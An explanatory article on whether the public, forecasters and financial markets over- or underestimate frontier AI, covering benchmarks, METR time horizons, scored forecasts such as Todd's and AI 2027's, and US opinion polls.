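# Overestimation and underestimation of frontier AI capabilities by the public and financial markets

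## What it means to overestimate or underestimate AI

People overestimate artificial intelligence (AI) when they believe it is more capable, is improving faster or will earn more than is actually the case. They underestimate it when they make the opposite mistake. The debate over which mistake is more common is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. The leading ones come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Legislators write rules, students pick careers and pension funds buy shares based on what they think these systems can do, so mistakes in either direction do harm.

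Much of the argument uses the word "hype", and people mean different things by it. When researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, interviewed colleagues and experts for their report *Beyond the AI Hype*, they found no shared meaning. Some interviewees had in mind start-ups whose valuations had outrun their profits. Others meant infrastructure spending that had outrun revenue, or organizations that put the AI label on work with little AI in it, and some were really talking about how soon the technology would deliver. Here, hype means public claims about a technology that exceed what the evidence supports. To check such a claim, one has to know what it is about, and there are at least five possibilities:

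1. Present capability, meaning what a system can do now under stated conditions of tools, time and cost, whether or not anyone uses it that way.
2. The speed of improvement from one generation of models to the next.
3. Reliability in ordinary use, or how often a system succeeds at the jobs people actually give it.
4. Economic effect, such as changes in output, wages and employment.
5. The value of particular companies, which depends on the profits their owners will eventually receive.

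A person can be wrong about several of these at once, and in opposite directions. Suppose an accountant tried a free chatbot in 2024, saw it get a calculation wrong and decided that AI was useless for her work. She still bought shares in an AI company, at a price that made sense only if the company would eventually earn $20 billion a year. Two years later, the best models could do most of her spreadsheet work, but several rivals sold equally good ones, prices had fallen, and the company earned $5 billion a year. She had underestimated the technology but overestimated the investment, because competition passed most of the benefit to customers.

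A technology's economic effect can also lag its capability by decades. The newsletter Understanding AI retells the economist Paul David's example of the electric motor, which firms first sold in the 1880s but factories did not widely use until the 1920s. Older factories drove every machine from one shaft, and owners had to redesign the building before they benefited from putting small motors at each workstation. An observer in 1890 could have judged the motor's capability correctly but expected its economic effect some thirty years too early.

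### Benchmarks, verifiable tasks and time horizons

Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One current benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games built by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a way to win. Humans can solve all of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reports that frontier models scored under 1 percent when the test launched in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) noted in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

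Once several models score close to full marks on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart, and replacing it is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of verifiable tasks, whose answers someone can check mechanically or with little effort. Formal proofs and code that comes with tests are other examples. Such tasks suit both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, a training method in which developers reward a model for attempts that reach the right answer. So models tend to improve fastest where improvement is easiest to measure. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated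 in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

The latest tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, show how widely AI performance can vary between tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). Where answers can be checked, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

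A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure at METR. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its simplest form, the curve they need looks like this:

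p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 40 hours, a working week, and that b is 1 for easy arithmetic. The model's chance of success is then 80% on a ten-hour task and 90% on a task of about four and a half hours. Readers who take a 40-hour horizon to mean that the model can reliably do a week's work therefore overestimate it.

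The hours measure how hard the task is for a person, not the time the model spends on it, which may be much shorter. They also don't cover every kind of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share METR's well-known chart as a sign that AI may soon replace office workers in general, even though the chart tracked software engineering tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on their largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a tenfold increase in a year. This growth rate seems more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's calculation to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift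 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The best models' horizons are even less certain because there are few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Multiplying the length of a task by a given factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

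### Why capability is hard to observe

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it, called a harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. With the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it selected, and it scored 62.7 percent. With the other, which preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, it scored 99.9 percent.

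The amount of reasoning also affects the score. Astra's standard score was 38.6 percent at a medium reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The medium run also cost more, about $48,000 compared with $26,000, because the model needed more moves to finish the games.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, took the gap as a reason to discount the headline number. That seems too strong, because the second harness, as ARC Prize describes it, supplied memory and not answers. The higher figure is the better measure of what Astra can do at its best, and the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models on equal terms. Ordinary users often work under worse conditions than either, with a hasty prompt and no tools, and a failure there is weak evidence of what the same model could do if used carefully. Scores can also overstate a model's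 ability because, as CFG notes, companies can tune a model for a particular benchmark or publish only its best results.

Models' abilities also vary across tasks, even within one occupation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents, models that carry out multi-step work by themselves, finish research tasks without human help. Between August and mid-October, the estimated rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Two people at the same company could therefore form opposite impressions of the agents, depending on which task they saw.

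Then there are the models that outsiders never see. An unreleased model is one that its developer runs internally or shares with selected partners but does not offer to the public. Everyone else judges AI by what is on sale, or by whatever they last tried. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a person whose impression is a year old has in mind a model with about a tenth of the current horizon. A developer whose internal model is four months ahead would be looking at roughly double the public one. (The four months are only for illustration, since outsiders cannot measure the real lead.)

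This gap can lead people to underestimate or overestimate a model, because those who cannot see it can neither appreciate its abilities nor check its maker's claims. Outside inspection only partly helps. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators unusual access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Early access raises a similar problem. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist and longtime industry critic Gary Marcus complained that enthusiasts had received an advance look at the model and skeptics had not.

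### Whose beliefs, and how to read them

The groups that matter most here are the general public, AI researchers, forecasters, company leaders and investors. Nobody can observe their beliefs directly, and each group provides a different kind of evidence of what it believes.

Public poll results depend on the wording of the questions and on what respondents take "AI" to mean. Surveys of AI researchers draw on people who know the technology, though many of them have no access to the newest internal models. Forecasters assign probabilities to questions with set dates, so others can score their accuracy afterwards. Some are superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record on earlier questions. A forecaster who gave an event a 20 percent chance was not necessarily wrong if it happened, so it takes many questions to show a tendency to overestimate or underestimate AI.

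Company leaders reveal their beliefs mainly through statements. They know the most about unreleased models but also gain the most from being believed, so it makes sense to give more weight to costly signals, meaning statements or acts that would harm the leaders if they were false.

A share price combines investors' guesses about capability, adoption, competition and interest rates into a single number, and investors with more money influence it more. If an AI company's shares fall after it announces a better model, investors may doubt the model, or may think somebody else will collect the profits.

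### "Overhyped" and "underestimated"

The two broad camps often accept the same scores but disagree about how far success on verifiable tasks carries over to everything else. Some writers take a position between the two, including Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

People who think AI is overhyped often start by criticizing how it is sold. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term was a marketing device from the start, and that it lumps protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots together as if they were one technology, so that a success in one lends credit to the others. In *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) add that the summer's hacking incidents resulted from poor security and that its mathematical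 results were less novel than they looked. (They wrote in September, before the larger mathematical results of the autumn.) Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, regards the people who build benchmarks as honest, but points out that mechanical scoring favors tidy tasks over the mess of real work. He calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one implied by Google's. Marcus accepts that Astra looks like a real advance but still expects many problems on open-ended tasks. The writer Ed Zitron argues, according to Understanding AI, that OpenAI will never turn a profit because its models cannot produce enough value to match what they cost to run.

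The opposing camp replies that most people judge AI by old models and memorable blunders. CFG argues that AI's potential to change society depends more on what it does best than on what it does worst, because users can choose where to apply it. Specialists also underestimate steady doubling. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in March 2026 that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative, and Benjamin Todd's scoring of forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), also suggests that forecasts have been too low. The argument is urgent because AI may speed up its own development. In September OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher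 a few days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, builds on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put recent progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. If that is right, projections from past progress are too low, and anyone waiting for economic statistics to confirm the change will find out late. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, and outsiders can check little because of Anthropic's redactions.

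## How forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

Several writers and research groups have compared AI forecasts from 2024, 2025 and early 2026 with what happened. The forecasts of test scores and revenue were mostly too low. Many famous predictions by company leaders and researchers were too high, though, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on output or employment so far.

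### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published on October 24, Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of results with what superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the general public had expected. He also had his own forecasts to score. In March 2025, he had argued that there was a significant chance by 2030 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do. In August 2025, he joined a forecasting panel that asked for exact numbers.

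| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% at end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
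| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had not expected a score of 97 percent on FrontierMath until 2030, so by his reckoning the models reached it more than three years early. He was more bullish than most of the panel, so the typical panelist was further off. Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14 percent by the end of 2026 and 33 percent by 2030, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent on one set of the questions. Todd gives a score of 53 percent for the end of 2025, so the size of the miss depends on the question set,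 but on either figure the models reached the experts' 2030 score about four years early.

Annualized revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Axios reported in October that OpenAI's was $20 billion lower than earlier accounts had said. But even at about $50 billion, OpenAI's annualized revenue combined with Anthropic's, which was around $65 billion in September, passed the superforecasters' figure three months early. Todd's own revenue forecast may have been too high. His median for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, though that counted all frontier companies.

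By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

The economy is the exception. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Some presumably expected this because they wrongly thought the models would still be weak. Anyone who expected in 2025 that a 94 percent score on FrontierMath would come with visible disruption in the national accounts has been wrong so far, and would have done better to forecast benchmark scores and economic effects separately.

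### What experts, superforecasters and the public expected

The panel Todd joined is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that ask experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities and numerical forecasts. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry. The institute plans to run the surveys for three years to track how the same people's views change.

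*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares forecasts made about nine months apart. Panelists answered the second wave of questions between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters had also taken part in the first wave the previous summer. They forecast how important AI would be in 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank as a 7 and electricity as an 8. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed.

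Respondents in the same wave forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, though for the 50 percent horizon. So the experts expected exponential growth, but at about half the rate. They also expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours only in 2030, against 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts here, which doesn't fit Todd's ranking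 very well. His verdict on the superforecasters may describe 2025 better than 2026.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the research project AI Impacts asked people who had published at top AI venues when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. He says AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

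LEAP's experts were closer when they answered a similar question in 2025. They gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), they disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them putting the chance at about 81 percent and another quarter at only 30 percent. Todd's estimate was 7 percent by December 2027, slightly below the median expert's, although he expected more progress than the experts did on the benchmarks. He explains that he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

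The researchers may have been so far out because publishing at a good conference doesn't make somebody an expert on how fast language models improve, and many of them work on other things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also warns that researchers give substantially different answers when a survey words the same question differently, so a median year is less reliable than it looks. Researchers' forecasts haven't always been poor, though. In the first survey in the series, from 2016, 352 researchers forecast 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that after six years their forecasts had been "just right" on the whole.

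One group of forecasters predicted benchmark scores well. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions about the coming year from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the best models' scores at the end of 2025. They expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. Their forecast was almost exact for a test of machine-learning research, but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test and about 13 points too low for a test of computer use. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, they expected 88 percent and the best model reached 80.9.

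A self-selected group expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd, who was bolder than most of LEAP, later expected for the end of 2026. But the group greatly underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 percent did.

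### Reading an S-curve as a straight line

Some of the slow forecasts came from a technical mistake about how scores rise. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, and had been treating it more like going from 10 to 12. His rule can't hold all the way up, because a score of 60 percent cannot double. It works better in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

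odds = p / (1 − p)

Here p is the score as a fraction. A model that scores 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds to 2 to 9 raises the score to 2/11, or 18.2%. The same doubling raises a score of 2% to 3.9%, 50% to 66.7%, and 90% to 94.7%, so it adds few points near the bottom or top of the scale.

If the odds of success double at regular intervals, the benchmark score follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. In the formula for the horizon curve, when b is 1, the odds of success on a task are h/t, so each doubling of the horizon h doubles the odds on every task. Steady exponential growth in horizons therefore produces an S-curve on a benchmark, and someone who looks only at the bottom of the curve will conclude that there is little progress.

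On FrontierMath, extrapolating the score gives a much lower forecast than extrapolating the odds of a correct answer. The best score rose from 2.0 percent in late November 2024 to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, a gain of about three points a month. A straight line from there would reach about 67 percent by the end of September 2026. Over the same 13 months, the odds doubled about five times, and nine more months at that rate would give a score of about 89 percent. Todd's figure for September is 94 percent.

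The method can also overshoot badly. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-Bench Verified because they reasoned that the benchmark was on the steep part of its S-curve. Rising from 71.7 to 88 percent required the odds to almost triple, but they rose by about two thirds. A writer at Epoch AI found the smaller rise slightly puzzling, since flawed questions probably make up only 5 to 10 percent of the test and various models had together solved 87 percent of it. Forecasters who use odds still have to guess how fast the odds will double, and that rate varies between benchmarks.

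Todd's other explanation is that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. He often put his forecast halfway between the two, which was too low because the faster trend continued.

### Predictions that were too high

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Four of the five are worth checking against the speaker's own words, since a grader can easily judge a vaguer or stronger claim than the speaker made.

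Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", or by September 2025. He added that it might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Most listeners would take "the code" to mean code in general, and on that reading he was wrong. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) criticizes the later narrowing of the claim to code written at Anthropic. The narrower claim may well be true, but he didn't make it in March 2025. Todd's allowance of up to 18 months would extend the deadline to September 2026, but the forecast would probably still be correct only on the narrower reading.

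Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He named no test and hedged with "probably". By the end of 2025, AI beat nearly everyone at some things, including olympiad mathematics. But when ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people could solve, came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. Musk's forecast was therefore probably wrong on any fair reading. According to Intelligibberish, he has renewed it year after year.

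Sam Altman's prediction about AI agents seems to deserve partial credit. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive wrote that agents "may" start working alongside employees that year and make a real difference to what businesses produce (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, while Intelligibberish gives it four points out of ten. Agents did more or less join the workforce, at least in software. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year. Agents did not visibly change the output of companies, but Altman had said only that they "may".

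Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made the oldest of these predictions. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said in 2016, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he allowed that it might take ten. The Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and a shortage persists. That is a good reason to reject his advice, and students who followed it missed out on a profession that needed more people. But headcounts are weak evidence about his forecast of how well software would read scans, because demand for a job can grow while machines take over some of its tasks.

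People repeat a forecast partly because it is extreme, so a list of widely repeated predictions will always make optimists look bad. The Ledger's one success was also an optimistic forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Skeptics have also been publicly wrong. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something like this year's mathematical results, and that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

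The investor Nathan Benaich publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months and later grades them himself. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that last year's ten predictions came out as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Lee criticizes the newest set for ending with "AGI 2027" without a definition. LEAP's equivalent question is specific enough to grade. It requires a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gives this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050.

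### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years month by month, with AI taking over its own development and surpassing human ability in 2027. Many readers took it as an extreme case of hype. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to score. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later, so slightly slower progress than the scenario describes would be close to what they expected.

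In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in February. For each measure, they calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. If the scenario predicted that something would take six months and it took eight, the pace was 75 percent. They estimated an overall pace of about 65 percent, or 75 to 84 percent if each prediction was counted separately instead of by category.

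Progress fell behind the forecast most clearly on software benchmarks. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, while the scenario had valuations of that size in June. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The result for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress ran at 104 percent of the pace in the central path from the team's model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in their published chart, which contained an error.

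By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the improvement is real. Todd notes that the story had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But the team had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which were among the weakest. The team acknowledged other failed predictions. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, American companies had not secured themselves against their own agents and more skilled criminal hackers, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not changed.

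Their own expectations have moved back and forth, most recently toward earlier dates. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than he expected over three to five months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the real world five months ahead of the story. Under their most aggressive model three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

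If METR's estimate is right, even the *AI 2027* team had become too cautious about the scenario's central claim, though progress on the visible benchmarks was slower than the scenario predicted. That is far from certain, because the estimate is rough and covers only one company.

### How far to trust the scoring

Todd's assessment is the work of one person and includes his own forecasts. He publishes his misses, but he had argued for fast progress in 2025 and had an interest in finding that the doubters did worse. Epoch AI's comparison is a useful check because it covers a different group of forecasters and its questions were fixed in advance. It confirms the large error on revenue but not a general error on benchmarks, where bullish forecasters did fairly well. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on benchmarks and slower revenue growth than occurred. Revenue is therefore the best-supported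 case of underestimation. Epoch AI's respondents underestimated it because many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while the three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, as Epoch AI points out.

The questions are also few, and they are not independent. Suppose a careful forecaster gives each of five quantities a 20 percent chance of ending up above her range. If the quantities were independent, all five would end up above her ranges about once in 3,000 tries. If one underlying trend drives them all, this could happen one time in five, and the five misses would amount to roughly one piece of evidence. Todd's account of his own errors suggests that his forecasts were nearer the second case, because most of his numbers depended on the same guess about whether the post-2024 trend would last.

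Forecasting panels need questions with checkable answers, which favors verifiable tasks, where AI has improved fastest. Nobody has a comparable score for how well models handle a difficult client or decide which project to drop. If progress there has been slower, forecasters may have been about right on AI progress in general but underestimated it on the tasks they were asked about. LEAP has tried to address this by asking panelists to predict how the panel will judge events later, but such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal found an error in how it presented one of them.

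Eighteen months is also a short time, and progress was unusually fast during it. The Forecasting Research Institute held an earlier tournament in 2022. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists several things the institute can learn only as the questions for 2030 come due, including whether people who are accurate over a year or two are also accurate over eight.

Forecasters can also be overconfident. Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90 percent confident in, for instance on how AI would rank in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer, whatever the result. People were overconfident on all of his questions, whether they expected a lot from AI or little.

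## What the public believes AI can do

On most of the tasks pollsters ask about, Americans who say AI does worse than people outnumber those who say it does better. Their ratings of AI have risen only slightly since 2023, although the models have improved a great deal. Yet in experiments, people tend to put too much trust in the individual AI answers they see. These findings are compatible because people use different evidence to judge a single answer than to form a general opinion of AI.

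### Comparisons with professionals

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison between the public and experts, based on two surveys that Pew Research Center ran in 2024. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. It asked both groups whether today's AI would do various tasks better than "people whose job it is" to do them. On driving, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the public thought it would. The two groups hardly differed on writing songs, at 16 percent of experts and 14 percent of the public. The public's figures ranged from 10 percent for parole decisions to 26 percent for medical diagnoses.

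The experts' answers don't establish what AI can do. They represent only the experts who chose to reply, and nearly half of those didn't think AI drives better than people. Part of the gap between the public and the experts comes from people who had no opinion. On customer service, 16 percent of the public weren't sure, compared with 4 percent of experts.

A year later, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* survey asked in more detail how capable AI was "compared to people who do these things professionally", and how capable it would be in a decade. YouGov interviewed 1,122 adult citizens online from August 8 to 11, 2025, starting the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. The table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers.

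| Task | Better than professionals now | About equal now | Worse now | Better in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 57% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 44% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 34% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 32% |
| Creating visual art | 20% | 24% | 42% | 28% |
| Writing news articles | 17% | 21% | 46% | 27% |
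| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 23% |
| Providing customer service | 15% | 22% | 50% | 25% |
| Writing TV scripts | 14% | 19% | 48% | 19% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 16% |

Many of the skeptical answers about the present were reasonable at the time, because the best models' time horizons on software tasks were only a few hours and a professional programmer's job involves much more than tasks of that length. The forecasts look weaker, since fewer than half of the respondents expected AI to be better than professional programmers by 2035.

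These expectations had also barely changed since 2023. In a YouGov poll that year, 55 percent expected AI to be better than professionals at translation within a decade, and 43 percent expected the same for software. In 2025 the figures were 57 and 44 percent. People who already expected fast progress in 2023 had no reason to change their answers, but those who hadn't expected it apparently didn't change theirs either.

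Gallup and Bentley University interviewed 3,270 adults between May 4 and 11, 2026. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that Americans still thought AI did worse than people on every task that the pollsters had asked about in both 2023 and 2026. But the share who said "worse" had fallen by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that decline was matched by a rise in the share who said AI does about as well as people. The share who said AI did better rose only for homework help, from 26 to 29 percent.

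In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI could think better or worse than the average person. A third said better, 29 percent said worse and a quarter said about the same. Respondents rated AI higher on factual questions, where 44 percent put it ahead of people and 18 percent put it behind. On complex reasoning, 33 percent put it ahead and 28 percent behind, and on creativity, 25 percent put it ahead and 37 percent behind. They rated AI's thinking only two points ahead of the average computer programmer's.

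Academic surveys are rarer, but at least one, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), asked AI researchers and the public about specific abilities. Its averages imply that about 63 percent of the researchers and 38 percent of the public thought AI could write a complex book. The figures were about 83 and 72 percent for a New York Times bestseller, and about 79 and 65 percent for running a political campaign. The public was least convinced about therapy, at roughly 27 percent, which fits YouGov's results.

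### Ability, approval and trust

Most well-known polls on AI don't measure what people think it can do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. In Pew's recent survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. These numbers don't show whether the worried majority thinks AI is powerful or useless. A parent might worry that a chatbot can write her son's essays well, or that it fills them with mistakes.

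Gallup's figures show that people can come to see AI as more harmful without thinking it less capable, so opinions about harm are a poor measure of perceived ability. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent, and among adults under 30 it rose from 36 to 47 percent. Yet their ratings of AI's abilities in 2026 were, if anything, slightly higher than in 2023.

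Answers to poll questions about the pace of AI development are also hard to interpret as beliefs about what AI can do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of respondents held that view. A respondent who says "too fast" may have noticed how quickly the models improve, or may just dislike seeing them everywhere.

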